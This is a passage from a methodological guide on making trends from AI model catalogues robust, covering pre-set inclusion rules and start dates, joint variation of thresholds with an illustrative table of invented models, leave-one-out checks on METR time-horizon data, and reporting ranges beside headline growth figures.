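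The compilers should then choose a main rule and start date and write down their reasons before they see the results, because someone who tries 20 start dates can nearly always find one that gives a dramatic trend. The main rule should also cover related versions of a model. Epoch AI's older guide has a field that staff use to leave the smaller members of a model family out of statistics, so that one design doesn't count several times.

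Next, the compilers should apply the old and new inclusion rules to the same frozen copy. If the catalogue's rule has never changed, they can compare it with a rule from another catalogue. They should separately count models that lack the information needed to apply one of the rules, because treating an unknown training cost as low would wrongly exclude expensive models whose developers keep their costs secret.

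They should then vary the start date and the threshold together, because the effect of one can depend on the other. Using the eight invented models, the table shows how much the average score grows per year as both vary.

| Rule | From year 1 | From year 2 | From year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.88 times | 1.89 times | 1.92 times |
| Scores of at least 10 | 1.71 times | 1.58 times | 1.92 times |
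| Scores of at least 15 | No models in year 1 | 1.58 times | 1.25 times |
| At least a third of the leader's score | 2.20 times | 2.39 times | 2.00 times |

The start date barely affects average growth when all models are included, but with a threshold of 15, moving the start date by one year reduces average growth from 1.58 to 1.25 times a year. An analyst who varied only the start date or only the threshold could miss how unstable the average is.

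Removing each leading model in turn is also useful, because a short trend can depend on a single release. Adding Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of 12 hours, to the five METR models from 2025 shortens the doubling time from about 118 days to 107. This calculation mixes figures from before and after the March correction, so a proper check would use corrected values for all six models. If one model changes the result this much, the compilers should name it.

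The compilers should report the range next to the main result. For the invented models, they could write that the average score grew by a factor of 1.88 a year, with a range of 1.25 to 2.39 under other rules and start dates, and that the best score doubled every year under all of them. The range shows only the effect of the choices the compilers tried, so it isn't a confidence interval. For METR's January data, the equivalent range is a doubling time of 89 to 197 days, mostly because of the choice of start date. Someone using the data to plan for next year should prepare for both ends of the range and recheck the forecast when METR measures the next leading model.
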